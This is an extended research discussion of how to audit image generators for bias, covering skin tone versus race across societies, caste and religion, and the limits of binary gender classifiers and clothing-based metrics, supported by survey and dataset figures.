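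## Surveys and community studies of skin tone and race in different societies

Even if every panel agreed on every skin tone, an auditor who used skin tone in place of race would still assume that people of the same race have similar skin tones and that people of different races have different ones. Geneticists have tested this assumption by measuring skin, and sociologists have tested it by comparing people's skin tone with the race they say they identify as.

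### Similar skin, distant ancestry

Skin colour depends on many genes, and populations on different continents evolved similar colours through different genes. *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* describes a model in which skin lightened independently in Europeans and East Asians after the two groups separated. In *The genetic architecture of human skin pigmentation*, Bose, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) trace much of the lightening in Europe to a variant of the gene SLC24A5 that nearly all Europeans now carry. The variant is rare in East Asia, where many people have fairly light skin because of variants in other genes, such as OCA2.

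In *A Population Genetic Signal of Polygenic Adaptation*, researchers tried to predict skin colour around the world from four genes that strongly affect it in Cape Verde, where people have both African and European ancestors. They predicted that light-skinned populations in East Asia and the Americas would be almost as dark as most African ones. An auditor who infers ancestry from skin colour can make a similar error in reverse, because people with very different ancestry can have similar skin colour.

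Skin colour also varies widely within continents. Bose and colleagues report that in Africa it ranges from very dark among Nilo-Saharan herders near the equator to much lighter among San hunter-gatherers in the south. *Focus on African diversity confirms complexity of skin pigmentation genetics* (Lasisi and Shriver, 2018) states that the ancestors of the KhoeSan, the wider group that includes the San, diverged from other populations about 100,000 years ago. A race classifier with American categories would probably label both the herders and the San "Black". In South Asia, the share of people with the European SLC24A5 variant differs greatly between populations, depending on latitude, ancestry, and caste or tribe.

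*The Admixture Structure and Genetic Variation of the Archipelago of Cape Verde* reports skin colour measurements from Cape Verde, made with a reflectometer, which calculates a melanin index from the light that skin reflects. The index ranged from 29.6 to 97.9, with an average of 53.4. It averaged 63.2 on the island of Santiago and 50.2 on neighbouring Fogo. These differences followed the islands' shares of West African ancestry, so skin colour can be informative about ancestry in a population descended from a light-skinned group and a dark-skinned one.

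*Genomic Ancestry, Self-Reported “Color” and Quantitative Measures of Skin Pigmentation* reports a correlation of only 0.26 between African ancestry and the melanin index in a Brazilian sample of siblings with mixed ancestry. The 54 people who called themselves white had an average index of 34.3, the 104 who called themselves brown averaged 37.2, and the 14 who called themselves black averaged 40.3. The standard deviations were between 2.6 and 3.8, so the groups overlapped a lot.

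If the readings in each group follow a bell curve, about nine white people, 26 brown people and two black people would have a melanin index between 36 and 38. The best possible rule for guessing someone's category from the index would be right about 66% of the time, compared with 60% for guessing "brown" for everyone. A sample of all Brazilians would probably include more very light and very dark people, who are easier to classify.

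### Ancestry and skin tone in Sony's dataset

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduced FHIBE, a collection that Sony AI built to test computer-vision systems for bias. It contains 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, who reported their own ancestry and chose their own skin tone from six reference colours. FHIBE is public, so other researchers can compare ancestry with skin tone.

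The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* lists the reference colours and the number of pictures for each skin tone. In this table, each person in a picture counts separately, and the lightness values and Monk tones follow from the published colours:

| Skin tone in FHIBE | Lightness (L*) | Nearest Monk tone by lightness | Pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
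| Very light | 74 | 5 | 533 |
| Light | 69 | 5 | 1,398 |
| Intermediate | 63 | 6 | 1,961 |
| Tan | 57 | 6 | 1,950 |
| Brown | 47 | 7 | 1,948 |
| Dark | 35 | 8 | 3,151 |

An auditor who matched these colours to the Monk scale by lightness and then applied Google's four bins would use only two of them. Everyone from "very light" to "tan" would go in the bin for tones 4 to 6, and everyone else would go in the bin for 7 and 8.

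The first of these bins would contain 5,842 pictures. In the whole dataset, 929 pictures show people who reported European ancestry and 713 show people who reported ancestry from the Americas, so at least 4,200 pictures in the bin, or 72%, must show people who reported neither. At least 150 pictures in the bin must show people of African ancestry, because the dataset has 5,249 pictures of people with African ancestry but only 5,099 of people with brown or dark skin.

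People with African ancestry also vary in skin tone. At least 2,098 of those 5,249 pictures, or 40%, show people who chose a skin tone lighter than "dark". The true number could be much higher, and anyone with the dataset could count it.

Ancestry isn't the same as race. FHIBE's "Africa" includes Egyptians and Moroccans, whom the US census has counted as white, and its "Asia" runs from Turkey to Japan. Many participants also named a smaller region, so a researcher could separate North Africans from West Africans. Sony AI notes in its data card that African and Asian ancestries are overrepresented and lighter skin is underrepresented. The counts therefore show that these overlaps exist, but not how common they are in the world's population.

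Participants' choices of skin tone are also much less certain than their answers about ancestry. When Sony's experts labelled a sample of the pictures, they chose the same apparent skin tone for only about half of them, the lowest agreement for any attribute they checked.

Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test software for tasks such as detecting faces. They note that researchers often use skin tone as a proxy for ancestry or race in these tests. In their results, performance differed much more between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by only one. This could be partly because dividing people into smaller groups usually widens the gap between the best and worst results. But some of their examples are hard to explain by skin tone. One face detector worked best for women of Asian ancestry with very light skin and worst for men of African ancestry with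 light skin. These skin tones are adjacent on the scale, so ancestry, gender or something related to them probably matters more here.

### Schooling in Latin America

Researchers can also test skin tone as a proxy for race by studying racial inequality. If skin tone captures what matters about race, it should predict schooling or income about as well as race does, and adding race to skin tone should improve the prediction only a little.

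Telles and colleagues compared interviewers' ratings of skin tone with the categories people chose for themselves from census-style lists in eight Latin American countries. People with darker skin had less schooling in all eight, even after accounting for parents' occupation, age, sex, region and size of town. A person one standard deviation darker than the national average had about 0.4 fewer years of schooling in Ecuador and 0.7 fewer in Bolivia.

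The results for the census categories depended on the country:

| Difference in years of schooling | Ignoring skin tone | Accounting for skin tone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil: brown people compared with white people | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Brazil: black people compared with white people | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| Bolivia: Quechua compared with non-indigenous people | −1.8 | −1.5 |
| Bolivia: Aymara compared with non-indigenous people | −1.8 | −1.3 |

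In Brazil, racial category did not improve predictions of schooling once the researchers knew people's skin tone, so skin tone was a very good proxy for race there, at least for this purpose. In Bolivia, most of the schooling disadvantage of Quechua and Aymara people remained after the researchers accounted for skin tone. In Guatemala, two Maya groups, the K'iche' and the Mam, had two to three fewer years of schooling, and this gap also persisted after the same adjustment.

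Telles and colleagues suggest that indigenous identity depends more on traits such as language and accent than on skin tone. They cite a classic study of an indigenous village in Mexico, whose residents knew that they looked much like most non-indigenous peasants in the area. Neither a skin-tone classifier nor a race classifier that used only faces could tell these villagers from their neighbours. A classifier that also used clothing might do better, but an image model could then raise its count of indigenous people by drawing everyone in traditional dress.

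Monk (2016), in *What do we mean when we say race?*, also found that skin tone predicted schooling and occupational status in Brazil better than the census category did. The lightest and darkest Brazilians differed by nearly two years of schooling. But Monk used a 2010 survey that Telles and colleagues also used, so his result isn't fully independent evidence.

These comparisons may also understate how useful race would be in an image audit, because people chose their own racial categories and status can influence that choice. In Ecuador, people who called themselves *mestizo* had more schooling than people who called themselves white. Telles and colleagues explain that, in such countries, lower-status people are more likely to identify as white than higher-status people of the same colour. In the Dominican Republic, some middle-class people have begun to call themselves *mulato*, which raises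 the average schooling of that group.

The relevant measure for generated people is the race viewers see. *Measures of “Race” and the Analysis of Racial Inequality in Brazil* reports larger racial gaps in earnings when interviewers classify people than when people classify themselves. Whether Brazil is majority white or majority black also depends on the classification. A fairer test of skin tone as a proxy for race would compare it with the race interviewers assign.

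### Income in the United States and its neighbours

Bailey, Saperstein and Penner (2014), in *Race, color, and income inequality across the Americas*, similarly compared how well interviewer-rated skin tone, the racial category people chose, and both together predicted household income per person in the United States and 18 Latin American countries. Their measure of fit penalised extra variables, so a more complicated model scored better only if its predictions were clearly better.

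Skin tone alone was the best predictor of household income in 11 of the 19 countries. The racial category did best in Brazil, Panama and Costa Rica, and the combination of the two did best in the United States, Ecuador and Guatemala. For schooling in Brazil, however, skin tone was a better predictor than race. The analyses of schooling and income also differ in design, since Bailey and colleagues deliberately didn't account for family background.

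In the United States, each step darker on a ten-step scale went with 11% less income. These are the gaps between each group and white Americans, converted to percentages from the published regression results:

| Income compared with white Americans | Ignoring skin tone | Accounting for skin tone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | −41% | −14% |
| Multiracial | −39% | −30% |
| Latino | −48% | −41% |
| American Indian | −66% | −63% |
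| Asian | 0% | +13% |

If skin tone were a complete substitute for race, every gap in the last column would be close to zero. The gap between Black and white Americans shrinks by about two thirds. The remaining gap isn't statistically significant, but it is very uncertain, ranging from 35% less income to 13% more. Black and white Americans differ so much in skin tone that it is hard to separate the effects of skin tone and race in a survey.

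Skin tone explains very little of the income gap for Latinos or American Indians. Bailey and colleagues found that immigration and education did not explain the Latino gap either. Asian Americans averaged 3.2 on the skin-tone scale and white Americans 1.7, yet their incomes were about the same before adjusting for skin tone. Skin tone is therefore a reasonable proxy for race when comparing the incomes of Black and white Americans, but a poor one for most other American comparisons.

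Contexts, a sociology magazine, describes a study by Junia Howell and Michael Emerson that compared how well five ways of classifying people by race captured inequality in income, education and self-rated health. A skin-colour rating that ignored ancestry was the least effective.

Darker skin isn't associated with lower income everywhere. In Panama, the people with the darkest skin had the highest average income, which Bailey and colleagues attribute partly to the migration of West Indian workers to jobs with large employers such as the Panama Canal Company. An auditor would therefore be wrong to treat a generated image of a dark-skinned Panamanian professional as unrealistic.

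### Same skin, different race thirteen years later

People with similar skin can also change the race they identify with. Freeman, Telles and Goldberg (2024), in *The changing relationship between racial identity and skin color in Brazil*, analysed six surveys of 8,804 Brazilians in total. Interviewers rated skin tone on an 11-step scale, which the researchers divided into light (1–3), medium (4–6) and dark (7–11). After accounting for age, education, region and other differences, they estimated how people in each group would identify:

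| Skin tone and self-identified race | 2010 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light, White | 77% | 59% |
| Light, Brown | 22% | 38% |
| Medium, White | 23% | under 7% |
| Medium, Black | 8% | 31% |
| Dark, Brown | 42% | 25% |
| Dark, Black | 56% | 74% |

Suppose an auditor has pictures of 100 Brazilians with medium skin and uses survey data to estimate how many of them are Black. The estimate is 8 with the 2010 figures and 31 with the 2023 figures.

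Freeman and colleagues suggest that the change was caused by growing Black consciousness and by Brazil's racial quotas, which Congress made compulsory at federal universities in 2012 and extended to civil service jobs in 2014. Among light-skinned people, part of the change may instead come from how interviewers rated skin tone. They rated 36% of people as light in 2010 and 43% in 2023, so the light group in 2023 probably included some people they would have rated as medium in 2010.

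Brazil's quota laws also required commissions to check whether applicants' appearance matched the race they claimed, so a difference between how people identify and how others see them has legal consequences there. Viewers' ideas of race can also change, and a race classifier trained on old labels would then become outdated, as would the conversion from skin tone to race.

### When skin tone is the right measure

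So far, skin tone has been a substitute for race. But an auditor who wants to test a model for colourism needs to measure skin tone itself.

Monk found that skin tone among Black Americans is associated with education, earnings, marriage, and mental and physical health. He writes that these inequalities often rival or exceed those between Black and white Americans as a whole. An audit that counted people only by race would miss a similar pattern in generated images, and would have missed the lighter skin that Flux gave Black people in prompts about jobs.

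Research on siblings makes it harder to explain these gaps by race or family background alone, because siblings usually grow up in the same household and others would often give them the same racial label. *Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026) cites work in which the sibling with darker skin tended to do worse in education and marriage, especially among women.

Maurya and colleagues looked for colourism in three commercial image generators: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's GPT-5 Image-mini and xAI's Grok 2 Image. For each of 210 occupations, they asked for an ID-style portrait of someone from a high-income family and one of someone from a low-income family. They ran each request in two versions, one of which also specified a plain background, a neutral expression and no make-up. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to assign a Monk tone to each of the 2,515 usable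 portraits. They chose it because it had matched Monk's own labels best of the three models they tested.

All three generators gave people from high-income families lighter skin. The effect was weakest in Grok, and the stricter version of the prompt reduced it only modestly. Each occupation appeared with both incomes, so the choice of jobs can't explain the difference.

This is good evidence that the generators associate wealth with lighter skin, but it doesn't establish colourism within a race. A generator would produce the same result if it drew rich baristas as white and poor ones as Black, or if it drew them all as Black but gave the rich ones lighter skin. Maurya and colleagues didn't label race, so their skin-tone measurements can't distinguish between these two explanations. Comparing images of "a Black barista from a high-income family" and "a Black barista from a low-income family"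 would come closer to testing colourism.

The labelling could also have exaggerated the effect. GPT-5 mini labelled skin tone from the whole portrait, including clothes that may have suggested wealth, and people's judgements of skin tone can depend on more than the skin. Repeating the labelling on cropped faces would show whether the rest of the portrait affected the labels.

An audit of colourism works best with both race labels and skin-tone measurements. The labels identify the people to compare, and the measurements show whether the model treats them differently by skin tone. In *Racial and Ethnic Inequality in Latin America*, Telles, Bailey and colleagues found disadvantages for Black and indigenous people as well as for people with darker skin, even after accounting for social origins.

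### Caste, religion and nationality

In much of Asia, some of the most important social differences don't correspond to skin tone or to the race categories that auditors use. FairFace puts all Indians in one category, whether they are Brahmins or Dalits, Hindus or Muslims, Tamils or Punjabis. It also has a single category for Chinese, Japanese and Korean people. If an image generator drew only upper-caste Hindus when asked for Indians, neither a skin-tone count nor FairFace would detect it.

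Caste and region correlate somewhat with skin colour. Bose and colleagues report that several gene variants affecting pigmentation are more common in some castes and tribes than in others, partly because people have long married within their own group. One variant associated with lighter skin is more common in northern and northeastern India than among Dravidian tribal groups in the south.

An auditor can infer little about a person's caste from their skin tone, because groups with different averages can still overlap, as Brazil's racial categories do. Treating light skin as a sign of high caste would also build a stereotype into the measurement. A generator could pass the audit by depicting Dalits with dark skin and Brahmins with light skin, although both groups include people of many skin tones.

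Religion is even harder to count from faces. Viewers may recognise a turban, a cross or a headscarf, but many religious people wear nothing that shows their faith. An audit that counts only visible symbols can give a higher score to a generator that puts every Muslim woman in a headscarf. To tell East Asian nationalities apart, viewers would probably have to rely on clothes, writing and buildings, so they might identify a Korean person in traditional dress but not one in a business suit.

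For differences such as caste and religion, examining the whole image may be more useful than labeling the person. A wedding, street or kitchen scene can show whose life a model depicts as typical of a country, even when nobody could identify these differences from a cropped portrait.

### Asking the people in question

In *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) treated members of South Asian communities as experts and asked them where text-to-image models fell short, rather than choosing categories in advance and counting them with software. They interpreted the answers in light of the marginalisation that participants reported in their own lives and of research on how dominant media portray other cultures.

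They concluded that image generators can reproduce an "outsiders gaze" on South Asian cultures, shaped by inequalities of power within the region and between South Asia and the rest of the world. This failure is in how a model portrays people and places, so it can persist even if the mix of skin tones is perfect.

Suppose a model generates 100 pictures of "a family in Lahore". The people have a realistic range of skin tones, and a classifier labels nearly all of them South Asian. But every family is wearing wedding clothes and sitting on the floor of a crumbling house. Someone from Lahore would immediately notice that the pictures look like a foreign travel brochure, but a skin-tone classifier would score them the same as pictures of the same people eating breakfast in an ordinary flat.

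The regional inequalities matter just as much. If the same model illustrated "South Asian culture" only with scenes from northern India, people in Bangladesh, Sri Lanka or southern India might feel left out, while many American viewers would see nothing wrong. Counting skin tones would probably do little to reveal the omission, because all these places have people with a wide range of skin tones.

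Qualitative studies of this kind can find failures that nobody thought to measure, but they can't establish how common those failures are. A participant who objects to a picture of a crumbling house may have seen the only such picture in a hundred. An auditor could turn the complaint into a category, generate a large set of pictures and have local annotators count how many fit it. The counts could also be used to compare models or check whether a new version had improved.

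The choice of participants affects what such a study finds. A panel of well-off Hindus from Delhi might not notice that Dalits or Muslims were missing from the images, or might regard their absence as normal. Recruiting people from marginalised groups would help, but they may disagree about what a good picture looks like. One person may want a model to show poverty in their district because it is real, while another may be tired of seeing only images of poverty.

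## What two gender categories record and leave out

Image audits nearly always sort people into men and women. A generated figure has no gender identity, so its label can only be the gender named in the prompt, a viewer's perception of the figure, or a classifier's prediction of how viewers would perceive it.

Auditors defend the two categories mostly on practical grounds. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* describes any gender assigned from appearance as an assumption based on social norms, but still uses two genders because appearance rarely shows that someone is non-binary and current software can't reliably detect it. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, add that labelling generated people is more acceptable than labelling real ones, because there is no real person to misidentify.

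Two categories can also be enough to show a large skew, such as the 76.4% share of men in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, which classification errors alone could hardly have produced. The paper treats its results as only indicative for the 16 of its 80 combinations of occupation and model that were within 9.8 percentage points of an even split.

*Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) gives the most careful version of the defence. Dong and Wang borrow the writer Julia Serano's distinction between traditional sexism, which favours men and masculinity over women and femininity, and oppositional sexism, which targets people who don't conform to gender norms, including trans people. Someone who harasses a stranger for looking like a woman acts on appearance without knowing how the stranger identifies, so perceived gender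 can be the right thing to measure for traditional sexism. They consider the same labels unsuitable and harmful for measuring oppositional sexism. By this argument, a count of men and women can validly show that a model rarely draws female engineers, but not whether it treats gender-nonconforming people fairly.

Dong and Wang also ask whose perception counts, and for bias in hiring they recommend training the software on how recruiters perceive applicants. An image audit would need the perceptions of the people who will see the pictures, and those people may disagree. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), researchers made male, female and neutral versions of synthetic faces. Some participants saw the "male" face as relatively feminine, some saw the "female" one as relatively masculine, and participants disagreed about whether the neutral one was male,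 female or neither. The researchers therefore analysed each participant's own ratings of masculinity and femininity instead of the intended labels. Auditors could similarly report that, for example, seven of ten viewers saw a figure as a woman.

### Trans and non-binary people in commercial services

The best-known test of gender classifiers on trans people used photographs of real people. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, collected 2,450 public Instagram photos, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had used to describe their own gender. They kept only clear pictures of a single face and ran them through services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. These are the shares that each service labelled correctly:

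| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |

The other three hashtags were #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender. The services could return only two genders, so their accuracy on these hashtags was necessarily 0%.

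Very small differences in score decided some labels. In a preliminary test, Clarifai gave a picture of a young woman next to a statue a score of 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male.

These error rates don't apply directly to image audits. Scheuerman and colleagues compared the labels with people's own account of their gender, whereas an audit of generated images has to measure what viewers see. They didn't ask viewers, some of whom might have taken some of the trans men for women. People who tag a photo #transman may also differ from other trans men. But the results suggest that classifiers become less reliable when people present their gender in ways that were rare in the training data, and image generators can depict such people too.

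Google dropped the labels "man" and "woman" from its image-labelling service in 2020; its face analysis had never included gender. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire gender classification from its face service. These decisions have little effect on image auditors' counts, because auditors mostly use open classifiers such as FairFace, DeepFace and CLIP.

### Which objections apply to generated people

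Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, reviewed 58 papers on automatic gender recognition. About 95% treated gender as binary, 72% as unchangeable and 60% as a matter of physical features. In one paper, the software had tagged a face as female, and the researchers wrote that they suspected "a man in a wig", without considering that the person might be trans.

In the same year, Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, in *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*, reported interviews with 13 trans people, three of whom worked in technology. Several rejected the idea that anyone can read gender from appearance, so adding more categories would not have satisfied them. Others feared surveillance, or thought that trans people would start to hold themselves to the software's standards. None could think of a way the software would benefit the people it classifies. Thirteen interviews are too few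 to show how common these views are, but readers can still judge the reasons behind them.

Many of the objections concern harm to the person being classified, so they don't apply to a generated figure. Nobody can misgender it, invade its privacy or deny it access to a public toilet. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) stresses that gender is a matter of self-identification and proposes giving users a say in how a system classifies them, but a generated figure can't tell an auditor that its label is wrong. These objections apply in full when someone uses an image generator to edit a photograph of a real person.

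The objection that classifiers lead people to treat hair or dress as settling someone's gender applies here. If a developer trains a model to draw more women and uses a classifier to count them, a short-haired engineer whom the classifier labels male would not count as a woman unless the model gave her long hair and lipstick. The model could reach an even split by making its women more stereotypical, and the gender count would show only the improvement. Users would then see those pictures, and future models might train on them.

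Keyes also argues that a two-category tool affects how researchers think. Twelve studies of social media and similar subjects used gender-recognition software, and none mentioned trans people. A researcher whose software can't classify someone has an incentive to remove that person from the data. Auditors of generated images have the same incentive, although the people they would remove aren't real.

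The two categories are also not universal. *Much Ado About Gender* (2023) describes binary gender as the product of centuries of European colonisation, which erased other genders in Indigenous and non-Western societies. Many hijras in South Asia identify as neither men nor women. An auditor using a two-category classifier would have to count every image of a hijra as a man or a woman, and could find an even split between the two in the output of a model that never generates images of hijras.

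Dong and Wang apply their criticism to generated people too, writing that labels reinforce a restrictive system of classification even when nobody applies them to real individuals. They would accept gender labels only where the labels help to fight discrimination, no other reasonable method would do, and the auditor keeps the harm as small as possible. This standard seems fair and not very hard to meet for an audit that finds a model draws nine out of ten engineers as male, but it is harder to meet for an audit that adds a gender count only because the software supplies one.

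### Hair, beards, make-up and dress

Even a classifier that accurately predicts which gender viewers see relies on cues whose meaning varies between societies. Among the Maasai of Kenya and Tanzania, women traditionally shave their heads and young warriors wear their hair long. A classifier that had learned to associate long hair with women could misclassify both.

Some evidence suggests that hair length affects how accurately classifiers identify the gender of African faces. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) tried to explain the high error rates for the darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades*, most of whom were African politicians. A classifier correctly identified the gender of 92% of darker-skinned women with long hair, 75% of darker-skinned women with short hair, and 90% of lighter-skinned women with short hair.

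In a set with equal numbers of men and darker-skinned women, changing the women's hair from long to short could therefore lower the measured share of women from 46% to 37.5%, even if the classifier classified every man correctly.

But hair can't be the whole explanation. Classifiers given no information about hair still correctly classified only 80% of darker-skinned women, compared with more than 95% of men and lighter-skinned women. The women with long and short hair were also different people, so other differences between them could account for part of the gap. According to Scheuerman and colleagues, the study found that the eyes, cheeks and lips mattered most, which could partly reflect make-up.

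Editing a picture gives better evidence about a single cue, because the rest of the face can stay much the same. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) describes an experiment in which Balakrishnan and colleagues edited faces this way and found bias from hair length, facial hair and age, but not from skin colour. *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021) reports how edits to two pictures changed FairFace's gender label. Short hair led to "male" even with make-up added, and removing most of a man's facial hair changed the label to "female". Make-up alone made little difference in one picture. In the other, it moved the result towards "male", though that edit also brightened the light. Two pictures are only a demonstration, but they suggest that FairFace relies more on hair and beards than on make-up.

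*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested the classifiers InsightFace, DeepFace and FairFace on images from two versions of Stable Diffusion and found that errors in gender labels affected some racial groups more than others.

These experiments reveal little about how classifiers handle headscarves, robes or jewellery. A headscarf hides the hair, so a classifier might treat the scarf as a sign of a woman and then mislabel a Saudi man in a headcloth. It might also mistake his long white robe for a dress, or a Rajasthani man's earrings for women's jewellery. A niqab could prevent the software from detecting a face, which would leave the woman out of the count and lower the measured share of women. Auditors could test for these errors by generating the same faces with and without each item and comparing the classifier's labels with those of viewers from the places depicted.

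Cropping images to the face would remove some clothing that misleads the classifier, but it would also remove clothing that local viewers use to judge gender presentation. Whether to crop therefore depends on whether the label should describe the face or the whole figure.

### What happens to unclear faces

Auditors can avoid forcing a gender onto an unclear figure by leaving it out, but that changes the result as well. Take 100 pictures in which a classifier finds 60 men, 20 women and 20 unclear figures. Auditors usually report

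share of women = women / (women + men)

which is 20/80, or 25%. If viewers would see all the unclear figures as women, the share is 40%, and if they would see them all as men, it is 20%.

Now suppose a model update gives ten of the 20 women short hair and loose work clothes, and the classifier labels them unclear. The counts become 60 men, 10 women and 30 unclear figures, and the reported share of women falls from 25% to 14%. The score gets worse even though the images of women have become less stereotypical. Google counted only confidently labelled faces for Imagen 3, so its results could have the same problem.

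Girrbach and colleagues removed figures of unclear gender on a much larger scale. They wrote 3,217 prompts for everyday situations, such as a person mowing the lawn, and generated 200 pictures per prompt with each of five models. A vision-language model, InternVL2, labelled the people as female, male or unclear. They dropped pictures with no people, pictures that showed both men and women, and 302,829 pictures in which nobody's gender was clear. They also dropped a prompt for a given model if fewer than 100 of its 200 pictures remained. This left 2,293,295 of about 3.2 million pictures.

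If the unclear pictures were put back, they would make up about 12% of the total. If that proportion held for every activity and place, women's share of the lawn-mowing pictures, which the researchers put at about 3%, would be between 3% and 15%, still a large skew. Their share of the shop pictures, which the researchers put at about 55%, would be between 48% and 60%, so it's uncertain whether women were a majority.

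The range can be much wider for a single prompt. A prompt with 100 men and 100 unclear figures barely meets the cutoff for the analysis. Its reported share of women is 0%, but the true share could be as high as 50%.

The filters also removed far more pictures for some kinds of prompt than for others. For the model Flux, they kept 97% of the pictures for occupations but only 58% of those for objects, such as "a person and a chair". Comparing occupations with objects therefore partly means comparing nearly all of one set of pictures with an unusually clear selection of the other. Publishing the numbers of men, women and unclear figures for each prompt would solve most of this problem, because readers could calculate the range themselves.

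Unclear figures are less of a problem in portraits. For *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), researchers manually sorted 15,000 pictures of hospital staff from six image models. They replaced only 68, mostly because these showed two people or nobody. Masks and head coverings sometimes hid the usual cues, but the researchers agreed on every such case.

They also found no androgynous figures. The models drew people with strongly marked sex characteristics, which made the labels easy to assign. This is a lack of diversity that a ratio of men to women can't measure. A model that drew half its surgeons as square-jawed men and half as women in heavy make-up would get a perfect score for gender balance.

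Adding a third category doesn't work very well. When Girrbach and colleagues allowed InternVL2 to answer "nonbinary", it gave that label to 332 of 5,675,715 detected people, or about one in 17,000. The image generators may have rarely drawn such people, or InternVL2 may have rarely used the label. Non-binary people don't share a look, so counting them this way could only reward a model for drawing whatever appearance the classifier labels "nonbinary". It is also unclear what share of the people in generated images should be non-binary.

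### Counting clothes instead of people

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, avoided classifying anyone's gender. They asked three image generators for "a man" and "a woman" in 16 situations, such as sitting at a table or riding a horse, and had people check the pictures for 15 items of clothing. Three workers judged each item, and the majority decided. The score is the average difference in how often the items appear:

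GEP = (|w₁ − m₁| + |w₂ − m₂| + … + |wₙ − mₙ|) / n

Here w₁ is the share of "woman" pictures that contain the first item, m₁ is the share of "man" pictures that contain it, and n is the number of items. A score of 0 means that each of these clothing items appears in the same share of "woman" and "man" pictures.

In a second test, the prompt also named one of the items, as in "a man in boots standing on a skateboard", and workers checked whether that item appeared in the image.

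| GEP score | Clothing not specified | Clothing specified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CogView2 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The scores understate the differences because they average over many items that rarely appear. If 45% of the women and none of the men wore dresses, 30% of the men and none of the women wore suits, and the other 13 items were equally common among women and men, the score would be only 0.05. The results for each item are more informative. DALL·E 2 drew jeans more often on women, while Stable Diffusion drew them more often on men. None of the three models drew men in dresses when prompted to.

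CogView2's low score doesn't show that it treats men and women alike. Zhang and colleagues point out that its pictures were poor and contained fewer recognisable clothes. The sample was also small, with 80 pictures per gender when the prompt didn't specify clothing, so chance alone could produce a score of about 0.02.

Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect each item from CLIP's representation of an image, which avoids paying workers to label images from every new model. The classifiers ranked the six scores in the table in the same order as the human labels did. They were less reliable for ranking individual items of clothing, with rank correlations between 0.23 and 0.73. An auditor could use them to compare models, but should probably check any claim about ties or skirts by eye.

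Counting clothes shows readers which cues were measured, which a classifier's gender label does not. A reader who learns that a model put suits on men and dresses on women can judge whether that matters. But the main test names the gender in the prompt, so it can't show how often a model draws women when asked for "a doctor". Using dresses to estimate the number of female doctors would again mean inferring gender from appearance. Dong and Wang note that treating long hair as a stand-in for femininity is itself a form of gender prediction.

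The list of items also reflects how people dress in a particular place. It includes ties, skirts and slacks, but no saris, headscarves or robes. If a model drew every Indian woman in a sari and every Indian man in a kurta, neither garment would add to the score. Zhang and colleagues designed the method so others can change the list, and local viewers could suggest items for it.

A gender count misses what people are doing as well as what they wear. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) shows pairs of pictures in which the man does the job and the woman poses for the camera. In every pair it includes from Fair Diffusion, a method for balancing who appears in generated images, the woman is still posing or idle. Each pair has one man and one woman, so its gender balance is perfect. The pairs are illustrations and can't show how common the pattern is, but an auditor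 could measure this by asking annotators whether each person is working.

### Pictures of trans and non-binary people

Prompts that explicitly mention trans and non-binary people show problems that audits using prompts like "a doctor" can't find. In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) combined gender-identity terms with ten prompt templates, including "person at a corporate event", and gave the prompts to DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Six annotators then described 984 of the images.

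Nudity appeared in 12% of pictures for trans terms and 14% of those for two-spirit, an Indigenous North American identity. Both rates were significantly higher than for plain terms such as "woman" and "man". Flags appeared in 18% of the pictures for "queer", and text or symbols in 28% of those for non-binary terms. The two-spirit pictures were the least realistic and often showed pairs of people in an approximation of traditional Indigenous dress. Most pictures contained no people of colour.

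Ungless and colleagues also noticed that the models often gave trans women features that people usually regard as masculine. Some trans women look like this, so no single picture is wrong. The depiction becomes a stereotype when a model rarely draws trans women any other way, which an auditor can only detect by looking at many pictures for the same prompt.

Safety filters complicated the measurements. Stable Diffusion replaced some pictures with a black square, most often for prompts containing "transgender", so the remaining pictures may understate how often it generated nudity. DALL·E 2 refused several requests for a smiling trans person stroking a dog, probably because its filter wrongly flagged "stroking". The researchers still found some pornographic pictures, so such filters can exclude trans people from harmless scenes without blocking all pornography.

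These models date from 2022 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe current models, but the method would still work. A gender classifier could label all pictures of trans women "female", and an auditor might count that as a success even if half of them showed the women nude.

Ungless and colleagues also surveyed and interviewed people who weren't cisgender, meaning their gender differs from the one assigned to them at birth. Respondents worried most about misrepresentation and widely rejected simple rules for blocking offensive pictures. They wanted better-chosen training data, a role for their communities and ways to customise the results. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024) studied users' experiences of Stable Diffusion across gender identities and nationalities. A user could make the complaint in its title about a set of pictures with equal numbers of women and men.
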